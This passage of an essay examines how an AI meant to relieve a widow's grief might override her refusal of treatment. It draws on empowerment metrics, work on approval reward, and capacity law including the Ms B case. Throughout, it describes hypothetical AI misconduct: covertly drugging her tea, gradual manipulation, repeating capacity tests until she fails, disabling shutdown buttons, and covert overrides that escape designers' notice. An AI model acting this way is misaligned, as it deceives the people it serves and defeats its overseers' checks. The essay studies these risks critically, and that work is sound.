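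### The AI's own acts and everyone else's

A designer who thinks overrides are bad might tell the AI to minimize them. That instruction would lead the AI to police others, even though it sounds like a stronger form of respect.

Suppose the widow's son plans to put the treatment in his mother's food, and then in his aunt's. The AI could stop him by secretly giving him a drug that removes his worry about them. That would be one override instead of two, so an AI that minimised the number of overrides would drug him. It would also have a reason to search for similar plans in other homes, since relatives, doctors and salespeople often override people's choices. It might listen to private conversations or confine people it expected to interfere with others.

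Nozick called this kind of goal a "utilitarianism of rights". Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* illustrates his contrast between goals and constraints with a sheriff who can execute an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people. A sheriff who aimed to minimize the number of innocent people killed would execute him, but a sheriff bound by a constraint against killing innocent people would not, because the constraint concerns what he himself does to the man.

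A limit on the AI's own acts would still let it protect the widow by telling her what her son is planning or by taking the food away. Neither would override the son's authority over his own life, since what his mother swallows is not his decision. But if the AI could protect her only by drugging him, it would have to let him go ahead.

A fixed limit can seem perverse because it forbids the AI from committing one override to prevent two. The usual answer is that the limit is based on people's claims against the AI, not on how bad overrides are for the world. The son has a claim not to be drugged by the AI, and his plans for his mother do not cancel it. People may disagree about whether this answer is satisfying when one override would prevent a large number of others. The limit is also preferable for an AI that nobody can correct, because without it the AI would override people based on its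 own predictions of what they will do, and nobody could stop it if it were wrong.

The limit must also apply to what the AI is doing now. If the designer told it to minimise its own overrides over its lifetime, it could dose the widow today to keep her grief from tempting it to override several people next year. Tarsney's view that nobody should tell one lie to avoid telling five later would rule this out.

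### What counts as interference

A penalty for overriding a person's choice and a ban on doing so both depend on the AI recognising an override. A secret dose is easy to recognise, but an AI that talks to the widow every day, orders her shopping and decides which messages to show her can steer her in many less obvious ways.

*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) groups reasons why influence may be unethical under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (roughly, serving someone else's interests instead of the person's own). It describes five ways influence can reduce a person's agency. The table applies each one to the widow.

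| How influence reduces agency | What the widow's AI might do |
|---|---|
| It removes options | Cancel the evenings she sets aside for the photographs by filling her diary |
| It attaches costs or offers to a choice | Tell her that her grandchildren will visit more often once she has had the treatment |
| It happens without consent | Put the treatment in her tea |
| It bypasses reason | Repeat that mourners who refuse treatment regret it, until the claim seems familiar and therefore true |
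| It is hard to resist | Flatter her, or plead with her in her husband's voice |

The five overlap, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues do not claim that everything on the list is always wrong. Employers attach an offer to a choice when they pay people to work, and a cook who follows a recipe gives up some agency for a better dinner. They also accept that rational persuasion is generally legitimate. If an AI honestly told the widow what the treatment does and why others had been glad of it, it would not be overriding her, even if this changed her mind.

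If the designer defines an override as only the covert dose, the AI will turn to other methods. Suppose a month of pressure would give it an 80 per cent chance of getting her to agree. She would then have 270 days of relief left to gain, worth 1,080 points, so the expected gain from pressure is 864. Without a penalty, the AI would prefer the covert dose, which gains 1,190. The penalty of 1,000 reduces that gain to 190, so the AI pressures her instead. A ban on dosing would have the same effect.

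A very broad definition fails in another way, by ruling out ordinary conversation. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues define influence as one agent taking an action that causes a change in another, which covers all human communication. If all influence counted as an override, an AI banned from overriding people could not tell her that it was raining. The designer could narrow the definition to cases where the AI hides its aim or its method. But that might still allow the pressure about her grandchildren, because she could see exactly what the AI was doing. The designer would need to consider costs and offers as well as secrecy.

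A limit on acts is especially hard to apply to withheld options. Suppose a group of widows meets in the town on Thursdays to talk about their husbands, and the AI never mentions it because it expects the meetings to prolong her grief. The AI has done nothing to her, but Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues count such omissions, since a system can remove an option by failing to provide a way to take it, and can bypass reason by withholding information. However, the AI cannot tell her about everything in the town, so it has to select. A designer could require it to select by what she would want to know, regardless of how the information would make her feel. It would then mention the group, though the rule would rely on the AI's estimate of her interests.

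Slow changes to what she wants are harder still. Over two years, the AI might play livelier music in the evenings, show her fewer photographs of her husband and steer conversation away from him. Each day's change would be too small to count as interference. By the end, she might ask for the treatment herself, so the AI could give it without incurring a penalty or breaking a ban.

A useful test of whether the AI interfered is whether she would have agreed at the start if it had told her what it was going to do and why. She would have refused the plan with the music and the photographs, but she might well have agreed to hear the arguments for the treatment once a year, even though they could also change her mind. Comparing her with the woman she would have become without the AI would not settle the question, since her friends would also have changed her in those two years without anyone objecting.

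## Respect for agency as a goal or a trait of character

Penalties and bans limit what an AI may do to the widow. A designer could instead give the AI a goal, such as protecting or expanding what she can bring about, or try to build an AI that takes pride in leaving people's decisions to them, as a decent neighbour might. Either approach might cover cases that a list of forbidden acts would miss, such as the two years of livelier music.

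### Empowerment

Researchers call the usual measure of what someone can bring about empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the person's action and S′ is the state of the world that follows. I is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among the available actions.

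If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose the widow is on a tiled floor and can stay where she is or step one tile in any of four directions. In the middle of the room she can reach five tiles, including her own, so her empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner she can reach three tiles, which gives about 1.6 bits. Locked in a cupboard that covers a single tile, she has zero bits. An AI trying to increase her empowerment would unlock the cupboard, and it would not need to know where she wanted to go.

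Early experiments relied on this advantage. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020) used a measure that is easier to compute, based on how widely a person's final states would vary if the person acted at random. Franzmeyer et al. (2022) trained agents to increase the number of states another agent could reach, for example by opening doors for it. These experiments did not test what a helper would do if someone wanted a door to stay shut.

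### Counting the goals a person could reach

Empowerment counts results without asking whether anyone might want them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed counting goals instead. For each goal g that a person might have, the AI estimates V(g), the probability that they would attain it if they tried. With the researchers' preferred settings, the person's power is:

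W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits.

The AI never tries to work out a person's goals, because Heitzig and Potham think goals change and cannot be reliably inferred from behaviour. It does model people's limited ability to choose well, so it avoids offering too many options. In one simple case, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how rationally the person chooses. This is about six when β is 2 and 19 when β is 3.

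The researchers tested a learning version of this AI in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a simulated person from a green square. The person wanted to reach the square, but the AI had no information about this goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

They also analysed mathematically what such an AI would tend to do in other situations.

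| Situation | What the AI would tend to do |
|---|---|
| It can commit itself to responding to certain words or buttons | Make the commitment, if the person is rational enough to use it |
| Someone orders an irreversible action | Ask for confirmation, perhaps more than once, and then obey |
| It could give someone the means to harm themselves | Provide them only if it expects the person to be rational and very unlikely to use them that way |
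| It could disable its own pause and destroy buttons | Usually keep only the pause button, though it might disable both if it thought itself very helpful |
| People would reach more of their goals if they held false beliefs about one another | Perhaps encourage the false beliefs |

The AI could protect the widow by committing to obey when she says no. If it does not know what she wants, it has a reason to make this commitment, because it can give her power by acting on what she says. Secrecy would not help the AI, because the metric depends on what she can bring about, not on what she notices. But the AI might still deceive her about other people.

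Whether the AI would dose her tea depends on how it explains her refusal. Suppose there are 100 things she might want next month, including ten that involve mourning, and she has a 50 per cent chance of attaining each. The treatment would help her sleep and concentrate, raising her chances to 70 per cent for the other 90, but it would reduce them to zero for the ten that involve mourning. If the AI thinks she would refuse the treatment whatever her goals were, it doses her, because leaving the tea alone gives her 4.64 bits of power and dosing it gives her 5.46.

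If the AI thinks she would take the treatment whenever it served her goals, leaving the tea alone gives her 5.54 bits, because she can then pursue all 100 goals effectively. That is slightly more than a covert dose would give her, so the AI leaves the tea alone. In both calculations, the ten goals that matter most to her count no more than any other ten. A commitment to obey her would make a covert dose less attractive only if it were binding.

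Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives a revised version of the metric from axioms. One axiom requires a person's power to depend only on how attainable their possible goals are, not on what those goals are. Another requires power to increase when some attainability moves from a harder goal to an easier one. If a woman's chance of becoming a concert pianist fell from 30 to 20 per cent while her chance of becoming a piano teacher rose from 70 to 80 per cent, her power would increase under this metric, even if she did not want to teach.

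These axioms fit the researchers' hypothesis that an AI can be safe and useful without knowing anyone's actual goals. The researchers leave empirical tests of the revised approach to a companion paper.

### A separate target for agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, propose that an AI pursue people's agency as a separate goal, alongside what people ask for. They argue that an AI that only tries to satisfy people's intentions will learn to change those intentions, since simple and predictable ones are easier to satisfy. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't. In the paper's simulations, AI systems could drastically change people's goals and values even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

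Their measure of agency adds up the value of the goals available to a person, accounting for how well the person could achieve each one. To discourage the AI from sacrificing one goal for another, they apply a penalty factor to any goal that has lost value. But the factor multiplies only the value the goal has left, so a goal that disappears completely contributes zero, however severe the factor is.

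Suppose mourning and seeing friends are each worth 10 to the widow, and the treatment would change these values to 0 and 25. The total rises from 20 to 25, and the penalty has no effect. A fixed deduction for each lost goal would correct this, but a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh it.

Mitelut and colleagues also count only goals that promote well-being, and they want AI systems to make more of these evaluations over time because people may misjudge how an action will affect their future agency. An AI that thought mourning was bad for the widow would not count it. The researchers suggest that AI systems that choose goals for people might be safer than systems that follow people's own goals. An AI that chose the widow's goals would be taking over her decisions to protect her agency.

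### Choices that reduce future options

An AI that maximises people's future options has a reason to block any choice that reduces them. Suppose a woman could lead any of eight lives, one of them as a nun. She has 3 bits of power while she is undecided, but none once she has taken vows she can never undo. The AI would have a reason to keep the convent available to her, but also to stop her from ever entering it. It would have a similar reason to hide a climber's ropes, since a fall could end all his options.

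In *On Liberty*, Mill considered a more extreme case, in which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill thought the law should not enforce the contract, because the man would be using his freedom to give it up for good. He wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free". The AI would also block the contract, but its reason for doing so applies to the nun and the climber too. Mill would have warned the climber about the danger and then let him go.

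One reply is that being able to make a binding choice is itself an option. Heitzig and Potham argue that their AI would eventually obey an irreversible order, because otherwise the person would never really have had the choice. In one simple model, where the person makes errors 10 per cent of the time, the AI asks for confirmation twice. But a more patient AI asks more times, so a very patient one might keep the woman waiting outside the convent for years. The reply is even weaker in the climber's case, because Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to withhold dangerous equipment from someone likely to be harmed by it.

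A better reply is that people are entitled to enough freedom, not to the greatest possible number of options. London and Heidari developed this idea in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which measures well-being by what people are able to do and be. They distinguish two entitlements. The first is the real freedom to live above a minimum level in basic respects, such as bodily health, emotions and control over one's surroundings. The second is the freedom to follow any reasonable life plan that does not infringe on other people's basic entitlements.

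In London and Heidari's model, an interaction is impermissible if it leaves a person with no way of living above the minimum. It may reduce a person's options if they still have such a way of living, they get something in return, and it does not restrict their considered life plans. This distinguishes Mill's slave, who loses freedom itself, from someone who works punishing hours because she loves her job. They hold that respect for her life plan counts against forcing her to take time off.

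They also explain how well-meant help can become unjustified paternalism. Supplying something a person lacks counts as assistance only if it also helps them pursue projects that contribute to their real freedom or well-being. The treatment would correct the widow's low mood but defeat her project of mourning her husband, so it would not count as assistance.

London and Heidari's model could still give an AI an excuse to overrule the widow. They distinguish people's considered values from their passing preferences, and treat it as a breakdown in agency when someone makes a momentous choice based on a preference that conflicts with those values. The AI could claim that her refusal is based on such a preference. London and Heidari do not currently intend anyone to automate their model, and this risk is a good reason not to automate it.

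### Whose goals the AI would be serving

An AI that protects people's agency needs to know when it has changed what someone wants. Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that researchers have no principled way to distinguish good advice from manipulation, since both can change a person's goals.

In his view, people usually make the distinction by tracing an action back to someone's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people see the press as Bob's doing. But Ahmed's own desires also have causes, such as his upbringing and whether he has eaten. An AI that understood all these causes might see no sharp difference between them and its own influence. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't, and an AI could excuse its own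 influence in the same way.

Byrnes considers several possible definitions of manipulation and thinks that none of them solves his problem:

- The AI could compare what the widow wants with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing. But true information can also change what she wants.
- It could ask what she would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes does not know how to train an AI to care about this, and he doubts that such reflection always has a definite result.
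- It could inform her without caring what she ends up wanting. But he thinks an AI can't explain something difficult well unless it cares whether the listener understands, and changing people's beliefs often changes their desires.

This criticism also applies to Heitzig and Potham's metric. It counts every goal a person might have, so an AI neither gains nor loses merely by replacing one of her goals with another. The two years of livelier music could make the widow want the treatment without reducing her measured power.

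Jacob Cannell is more optimistic. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he argues that much of what people value comes from a drive for empowerment, and he expects powerful AIs to have to deal with manipulation anyway. Byrnes replies that an AI might guard its own goals without learning anything useful about ours. An AI that wants paperclips would resist any change to that goal because the change would lead to fewer paperclips, whereas people are often still finding out what they want.

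A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a capable AI would need a workable idea of non-manipulation, because it must divide problems into smaller ones, and the parts of it that work on them must not rewrite one another's goals. Byrnes doubts that minds consist of separate parts in this sense. Even if the commenter is right, the AI would need a reason to treat the widow as it treats its own parts.

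### Approval Reward

People often respect each other's decisions without being able to define manipulation. Byrnes attributes much of this to Approval Reward, the reward a person gets when someone they like or admire feels good about them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he explains how this reward could make someone behave well when nobody is watching.

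A child feels good when his mother is pleased with him. Later he gets some of the same feeling from imagining what she would think. Eventually he takes pride in following the rules she taught him, even when he is alone. Byrnes thinks this works because the brain's reward system responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, so merely considering something shameful can feel bad.

He contrasts this with a programmer who presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. The robot would learn to want to be seen following the rules, and would cheat whenever it could do so safely.

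An AI with the child's kind of pride might refrain from drugging the widow's tea because it would dislike being the sort of AI that drugs people. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks normal people would say they should try something else if the people they are trying to help really dislike the proposed help. Such pride could also discourage the AI from pressuring the widow or gradually changing her tastes, even if no designer had listed those acts as overrides.

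Byrnes does not expect AIs that learn by trial and error to have Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately include it, and he says nobody knows how to do that yet. Language models learn from human writing, so they already behave to some extent as if they had it. Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour will last as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he does not expect language models to become AGI.

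*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways an AI might come to take pride in a virtue. In one, the "person-first" path, the AI admires someone and adopts what that person values. The paper raises the concern that this would teach the AI to seem honest instead of being honest, because its admirers can only reward what they see. An AI might likewise learn to seem respectful while secretly putting a treatment in someone's tea.

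On the "desire-first" path, the AI already enjoys something, comes to admire others who share the interest, and then takes pride in it. Byrnes thinks an AI that hated being confused might come to take pride in being honest and clear with people. He prefers this path, but his main example is honesty, which would only partly protect the widow. An honest AI could not secretly dose her, but it might argue with her for months. Byrnes favours a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" AI that would keep pressing someone it thought was making an important mistake.

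### Whether pride would survive great power

Byrnes uses a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist to reach his cautious hope that such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power. The pessimist argues that much human decency comes from wanting to be admired, and that an AI with the same desire could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

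The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who cannot reward them, such as a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, so this motive gives an AI no reason to seize power. The pessimist answers that pride still depends on occasional contact with people who can object, and that people with unchecked power often start behaving badly. The optimist thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through thirty years of great power in Singapore, but admits that his power was not absolute. One leader is also weak evidence about an AI that nobody can stop.

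The optimist's better evidence comes from Byrnes's feelings. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he is happy to disagree with people in public when he knows it will annoy them. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreements would probably worry him more than the lie. This suggests that he cares about being honest and correct, though the evidence is one person's self-report.

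The pessimist's more technical objection is that the AI may go wrong whether or not it keeps learning. If it keeps learning from people's approval, it may eventually meet situations where approval no longer matches what its designers wanted. For example, it might learn from the gratitude of thousands of mourners who were secretly treated. If it stops learning, its old lessons may not fit new circumstances. An AI that had learned never to put drugs in tea might not apply the lesson to a device that changes moods from across the room. Byrnes has no solution to this dilemma, but he leans towards letting the AI keep learning.

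### Gradual changes in norms

Even an AI that sincerely followed social norms could change them. Byrnes's pessimist worries that an AI with both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward would slowly and unintentionally move society towards hedonium, without ever breaking the norms of the time. In the widow's case, it might first make treatment for grief easier to get, then encourage people to admire those who accept it. Years later, most people might think it cruel to let a widow refuse.

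The optimist expects the AI's sense of virtue to be more far-sighted than this. An AI that cared about its influence on the world would notice the pattern and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AI could plan ahead. The pessimist calls the optimist inconsistent for relying on pride to keep the AI from pursuing distant results ruthlessly while also expecting it to care about them. The optimist sees no contradiction, because Approval Reward can produce both the desire to act well now and the desire to have helped bring about a good future.

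The optimist is right that one agent can have both motives, but this does not determine which one the AI would act on when they conflicted. Foresight helps only if the AI recognises the change as bad. If it thought of its influence as helpful advice, it might look back on the decline of mourning with pride. It would need to judge its plans by what people think before it influences them. Byrnes similarly notes that people who have been brainwashed are happy about it afterwards.

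He seems to have become more hopeful about this problem. In his earlier post on empowerment, he worried that the desire for good feelings would eventually win. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he concludes that this is possible but not inevitable, and that designers need to get the balance right.

### A middle strength of sympathy

The optimist also argues that such a balance must exist somewhere between a Sympathy Reward too weak to matter and one strong enough to override every other motive. Byrnes's pessimist mostly accepts this, but points out that the argument is not airtight and does little to help designers who do not know the right setting.

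There may also be no single setting that works in every situation an AI would face. Suppose the AI multiplies each point of the widow's felt welfare by s, the strength of its sympathy. Making her soup would give her 5 points and take the AI 1 point of effort, so it makes the soup when s is above 0.2. Secretly dosing her would give her 1,190 points, by the earlier figures, and the AI would lose 1,000 points of pride, so it doses her only when s is above 0.84. If s is between 0.2 and 0.84, the AI makes her soup and does not dose her tea.

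If her grief were going to last 3,000 days instead of 300, the dose would give her 11,990 points, and the AI would dose her whenever s was above about 0.08. Any sympathy strong enough to make the AI cook for her would then also make it drug her. Very weak sympathy would still make the AI useless and very strong sympathy would still make it ruthless, but no strength in between would work for this widow.

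In this example, pride works like a fixed penalty. An AI's pride might instead grow with the seriousness of the override, or keep the AI from even considering drugging people. Either would widen the range, but the optimist's argument does not show that Approval Reward would produce that kind of pride.

Even if a suitable range exists, designers would have to find it before the AI escaped their control. Tests on a weak AI might not reveal the upper limit, because it would have few chances to override anyone. The AI's pride could also weaken as it learned from people whose norms it had helped to change, and sympathy that was once safely weak could then be too strong. If the AI's overrides were covert, its designers might never find out.

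## When a person's capacity to choose is in doubt

An AI that never overrode a stated choice would let a delirious man climb out of a window. Respect for agency protects people's decisions, but some of what people say and do is barely a decision. They may have the facts wrong, be under threat, or be too ill to think clearly. An AI that looks after people has to recognise such cases, but if it also wants to relieve a widow's grief, it has a reason to judge her incapable of deciding for herself.

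### What makes a choice voluntary

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that when the unsafe bridge might harm the man but is not certain to, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others may therefore warn him but not stop him. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting. The last exception might cover the widow on the night her husband died. It is much less likely to cover her after months of mourning, when she can explain why she refuses the treatment.

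The philosopher Joel Feinberg turned exceptions like these into a general account of voluntary choice. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person:

- makes it under coercion or duress;
- is mistaken about a relevant fact, such as whether the white powder is salt or poison;
- is in an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking;
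- reasons badly; or
- has not considered it carefully.

Few choices are fully voluntary, so Feinberg asked only that a choice be "voluntary enough". The more serious and irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. A man may buy a hat on impulse, but his friends could reasonably ask him to wait a day before he signs away his house.

On Feinberg's account, later approval does not excuse interference. Young people may choose to smoke even though they know that older people tend to regret it, and that regret does not make the young people's choice less voluntary. By the same reasoning, the widow's gratitude next summer would not justify the tea.

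*Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of university notes on Feinberg, lists risks so unreasonable that others can presume the choice to take them is not voluntary until the person shows otherwise. This part of the account is easier to abuse, because an AI that cares only about feelings will always consider it unreasonable to refuse a harmless cure for grief.

Arneson doubts that voluntariness can matter so much morally. A man who races his car on a foggy road may be acting on impulse but entirely in character. Someone else may make a series of careful choices that all end in disaster. Arneson concludes that hard paternalism is sometimes right, particularly when much good is at stake and the interference is slight. The tea fits that description fairly well. But anyone who justified it this way would have to admit that they were overruling a competent woman, whereas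 an AI that declared her incompetent could still claim to respect competent people's choices.

### Legal tests of capacity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* links the medical idea of capacity to informed consent, which developed in the second half of the twentieth century in response to widespread paternalism by doctors. In England and Wales, the current test is in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Under its first part, *Persons who lack capacity*, someone is unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of the following:

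1. understand the relevant information;
2. retain it;
3. use or weigh it in making the decision;
4. communicate the decision by some means.

Assessors must try explaining the matter in a suitable way, for example with simple language or pictures, before concluding that someone is unable to understand it. Capacity also depends on the decision. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, notes that a person may be able to make simple decisions but not a complicated one, such as whether to move into a care home.

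The widow passes all four parts of the test. An AI looking for a reason to fail her would probably focus on the third, weighing information, because nobody can observe it directly. An assessor sees only her conclusion and the reasons she gives, and may find it hard to judge her reasoning without judging her values. Hass (2022) argues that assessors cannot rationally leave a patient's values out of the judgment, although people often present the standard test as value-neutral.

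Judgments of capacity can also depend on the assessor's values and the type of refusal. In Ertle's (2025) *Assessing medical decision-making capacity*, clinicians who valued autonomy were more likely to find that a patient had capacity than those who put health and safety first. *Medical Providers' Views Vary on Refusals of Life-Sustaining Treatment* reports that medical staff doubted the capacity of patients who refused life-saving surgery more than that of patients who asked to have a pacemaker deactivated.

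### Depression, addiction, dementia and childhood

A severely depressed man may understand that most patients improve with treatment but refuse it because he believes he deserves to suffer. He can repeat the facts, but his illness may prevent him from using them to decide. Treating him could restore that ability, which is a strong argument for soft paternalism. The same argument is dangerous in the widow's case, because an AI could claim that it must remove her grief before she can think clearly about whether to keep it. The relevant difference is whether a person's mood has damaged their reasoning, and strong feeling alone does not show that it has.

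An addict's capacity to choose may change within a week. On Monday he books himself into a clinic, and on Thursday, in withdrawal, he cancels and asks for the drug. He understands the facts on both days, but by Thursday the craving may have stopped him from weighing them. An AI moved by his feelings would have a reason to prefer Thursday's decision, since the drug would end his distress at once. If the same motive influenced how it judged his capacity, it might conclude that he was thinking clearly on Thursday and was confused on Monday.

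Dementia can take away a person's ability to make some decisions but not others. A man who forgets that his wife has died may ask for her every evening, and grieve again each time someone tells him she is dead. He cannot remember the answer, so an evasive one may be the kindest. But he can still choose his clothes and decide whether he wants company. An AI that found lying to him worked well might go on to lie about his food, his money and his visitors.

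A young child who is afraid of an injection usually can't weigh a minute of pain against years of illness, so a parent may overrule the child, as in Slote's example of the visit to the doctor. Fear can have the same effect on adults. In the English case *Re MB* (1997), a pregnant woman agreed to a caesarean but panicked at the anaesthetic needle. The Court of Appeal held that her panic had temporarily taken away her capacity. Unlike the widow, who has never wanted the treatment, the woman had already said she wanted the operation.

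*The Duty Against Paternalism* argues that children and people without mental capacity can be free even if they are not autonomous, and that their freedom also deserves protection. It rejects the assumption, often made by soft paternalists, that they can set a choice aside once they have shown it to be defective. Even someone who thinks this argument goes too far could accept that the man with dementia has some claim to be left alone in his armchair.

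### The case of Ms B

*Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), a case in the High Court of England and Wales, shows how compassionate people can fail to act on a competent refusal. In February 2001, a bleed in Ms B's spinal cord paralysed her from the neck down and left her unable to breathe without a ventilator. After surgery in March allowed her to speak again, she asked doctors to switch the ventilator off, knowing that she would almost certainly die.

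In April, two psychiatrists at the hospital found that Ms B had the capacity to decide. Staff began preparing to turn off her ventilator and agreed to give her three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. Then one psychiatrist changed her report, the other followed, and the hospital called off the preparations. In August, an independent psychiatrist found Ms B competent and not depressed. The hospital accepted his opinion but kept her on the ventilator.

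Her doctors instead offered "one-way weaning", in which they would reduce the number of breaths the ventilator gave her over about three weeks and not increase it again if she struggled. Her chance of breathing unaided was less than 1 per cent. She refused because she expected a slow and painful death, and the programme did not include painkillers.

The consultants who treated Ms B knew her well and liked her, and one told the court that she felt she was being asked to kill her. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, praised their care and sympathised with them, but concluded that the weaning programme seemed designed to help the clinicians and other carers, not Ms B. The programme looks like a response to personal distress, because it would have spared the consultants an act they could not face while making Ms B's death worse.

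The hospital trust argued that anger, dependence on others or a year in intensive care might have eroded Ms B's capacity. The judge, Butler-Sloss, said that a psychiatrist who gave evidence had looked throughout for reasons to think her incompetent, but finally accepted that none applied. A surgeon argued that Ms B could not give informed consent until she had experienced rehabilitation and life outside hospital, which might take two years. Butler-Sloss replied that on this view no patient could choose whether to enter rehabilitation, because they would need to have experienced it already.

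The judge held that Ms B had been competent since August and that the Trust had treated her unlawfully from then on. Stauch's *Comment on Re B* gives the damages as £100. Doctors who could not bring themselves to switch off the ventilator had a duty to find others who would. Ms B moved to another hospital, where doctors withdrew the ventilator, and she died that April.

The judge, Butler-Sloss, relied heavily on Dr Sensky, a psychiatrist instructed by the Official Solicitor to help the court. He said the clinicians should have first considered whether Ms B was able to make the decision, but had instead started from their own inability to accept it. Ms B considered life on a ventilator worse than death, and the clinicians disagreed. Butler-Sloss warned of "a benevolent paternalism" that fails to recognise a severely disabled patient's autonomy.

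Stauch finds a tension in the judgment. English courts had held that competent patients may refuse treatment for no reason at all, yet this court examined Ms B's reasons at length, apparently as a condition of finding her competent. Ms B was unusually articulate. If the widow said only "because he was my husband", she might do less well before an assessor who hoped to find her incompetent.

### Substitutes for present consent

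When a patient can't make their own decision, a carer may look for other evidence of what the patient wants. The carer can use the patient's earlier instructions, predict their preferences, or consider what they would want if they knew more. These methods can help when a patient is unconscious, but an AI could also use them as an excuse to overrule a patient who has just said no.

Some earlier instructions are Ulysses contracts, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder may ask doctors while she is well to admit her to hospital when she next becomes manic, even if she objects then. As Arneson describes Feinberg's account, a person's past voluntary choice can rightfully bind them in the present. Holding the woman to her contract is soft paternalism as long as mania has damaged her capacity to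 choose.

But suppose the widow, at thirty, ticked a box asking for treatment of any low mood that lasted more than three months, whatever she might say later. If the AI followed that instruction, it would overrule a competent woman because of a choice she made before she had ever lost a husband, and it could claim that she had consented. A defender might reply that she was free to bind herself, but Mill thought that freedom had limits, since he rejected contracts of slavery. A designer could let her cancel the instruction whenever she has capacity, but then the AI would have to judge her capacity again.

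Instructions also need interpretation. Ms B had written a living will in 1999, after an earlier bleed, but doctors told her it was not specific enough to authorise withdrawing ventilation. An AI acting to relieve suffering could interpret vague permission for treatment broadly and a vague refusal narrowly.

Bioethicists have discussed software that would predict what a patient would choose, partly because relatives may judge this poorly. A prediction could be useful when the patient is unconscious. But it is hard paternalism for an AI to use one to overrule someone who is awake and has given a different answer. If 95 per cent of mourners like the widow would accept treatment, the AI might treat her refusal as a symptom. People with unusual values would be most at risk, because a system trained mostly on other people would predict their choices least accurately.

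An AI could also ask what the widow would want if she were better informed. If she is missing a fact, the AI can tell her. For example, if she refuses the treatment because she wrongly thinks it would erase her memories, a correction may change her mind and leaves the decision with her. But the AI might say that she lacks the experience of life without grief, which only the treatment could give her. The surgeon made a similar argument about Ms B. He had known patients who wanted to die in the period soon after an injury and were later grateful to be alive, though he conceded that his research included nobody who had returned home on a ventilator. He could have told her about better evidence if he had it, but it would not have given him the right to decide for her.

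In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that people who claim to serve someone's "real" self can ignore what that person actually says. He distinguished forcing a man to do something for his own good from claiming that the man was not being forced because his wiser self had agreed.

Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, finds a similar problem in attempts to justify hard paternalism by consent. He argues that even the better attempts depend on the claim that the interference does good. He wants policymakers to drop the supposed consent and openly weigh the benefit against the loss of liberty. He also accuses Feinberg of stretching the concept of soft paternalism to cover cases of hard paternalism. Someone checking an AI's records would find it harder to notice an override listed as "she would have agreed" than one listed as "she refused".

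### Why an empathic AI would find people incompetent

A penalty or ban on overriding competent choices does not protect the widow once the AI decides she is incompetent. By the earlier figures, the AI would gain the 1,190 points from a covert dose if it found her incompetent, and nothing if it found her competent. It therefore has a motive to find her incompetent regardless of how well she thinks.

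An AI inclined to override a person's choice could find her incapable without falsifying anything, by repeating the assessment until she failed. Suppose a competent woman has a 10 per cent chance of failing any one assessment, because she has slept badly or is tired of the questions. If the AI assesses her every morning and acts on the first failure, she has a 52 per cent chance of failing at least once within a week and a 96 per cent chance within 30 days, assuming the results are independent. Each assessment could be fair, but the procedure as a whole would almost certainly find her incapable.

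English courts have held that a more serious decision requires greater capacity, and Feinberg's standard rises with the possible harm. If the AI measures harm by felt welfare, it could count her grief against her twice, as a sign that she cannot think clearly and as a reason to demand stronger proof that she can. The people in most pain would then find it hardest to show that they have capacity.

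Research on moral typecasting suggests that people may see those who suffer as less able to act for themselves. An AI without this habit could still be biased towards finding them incompetent, because it would favour whichever finding allowed it to relieve their suffering. For the same reason, it might also find people competent too easily. If a severely depressed man listlessly agreed to a sedative, the AI would have little reason to ask whether he had understood.

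### Safeguards and what survives without control

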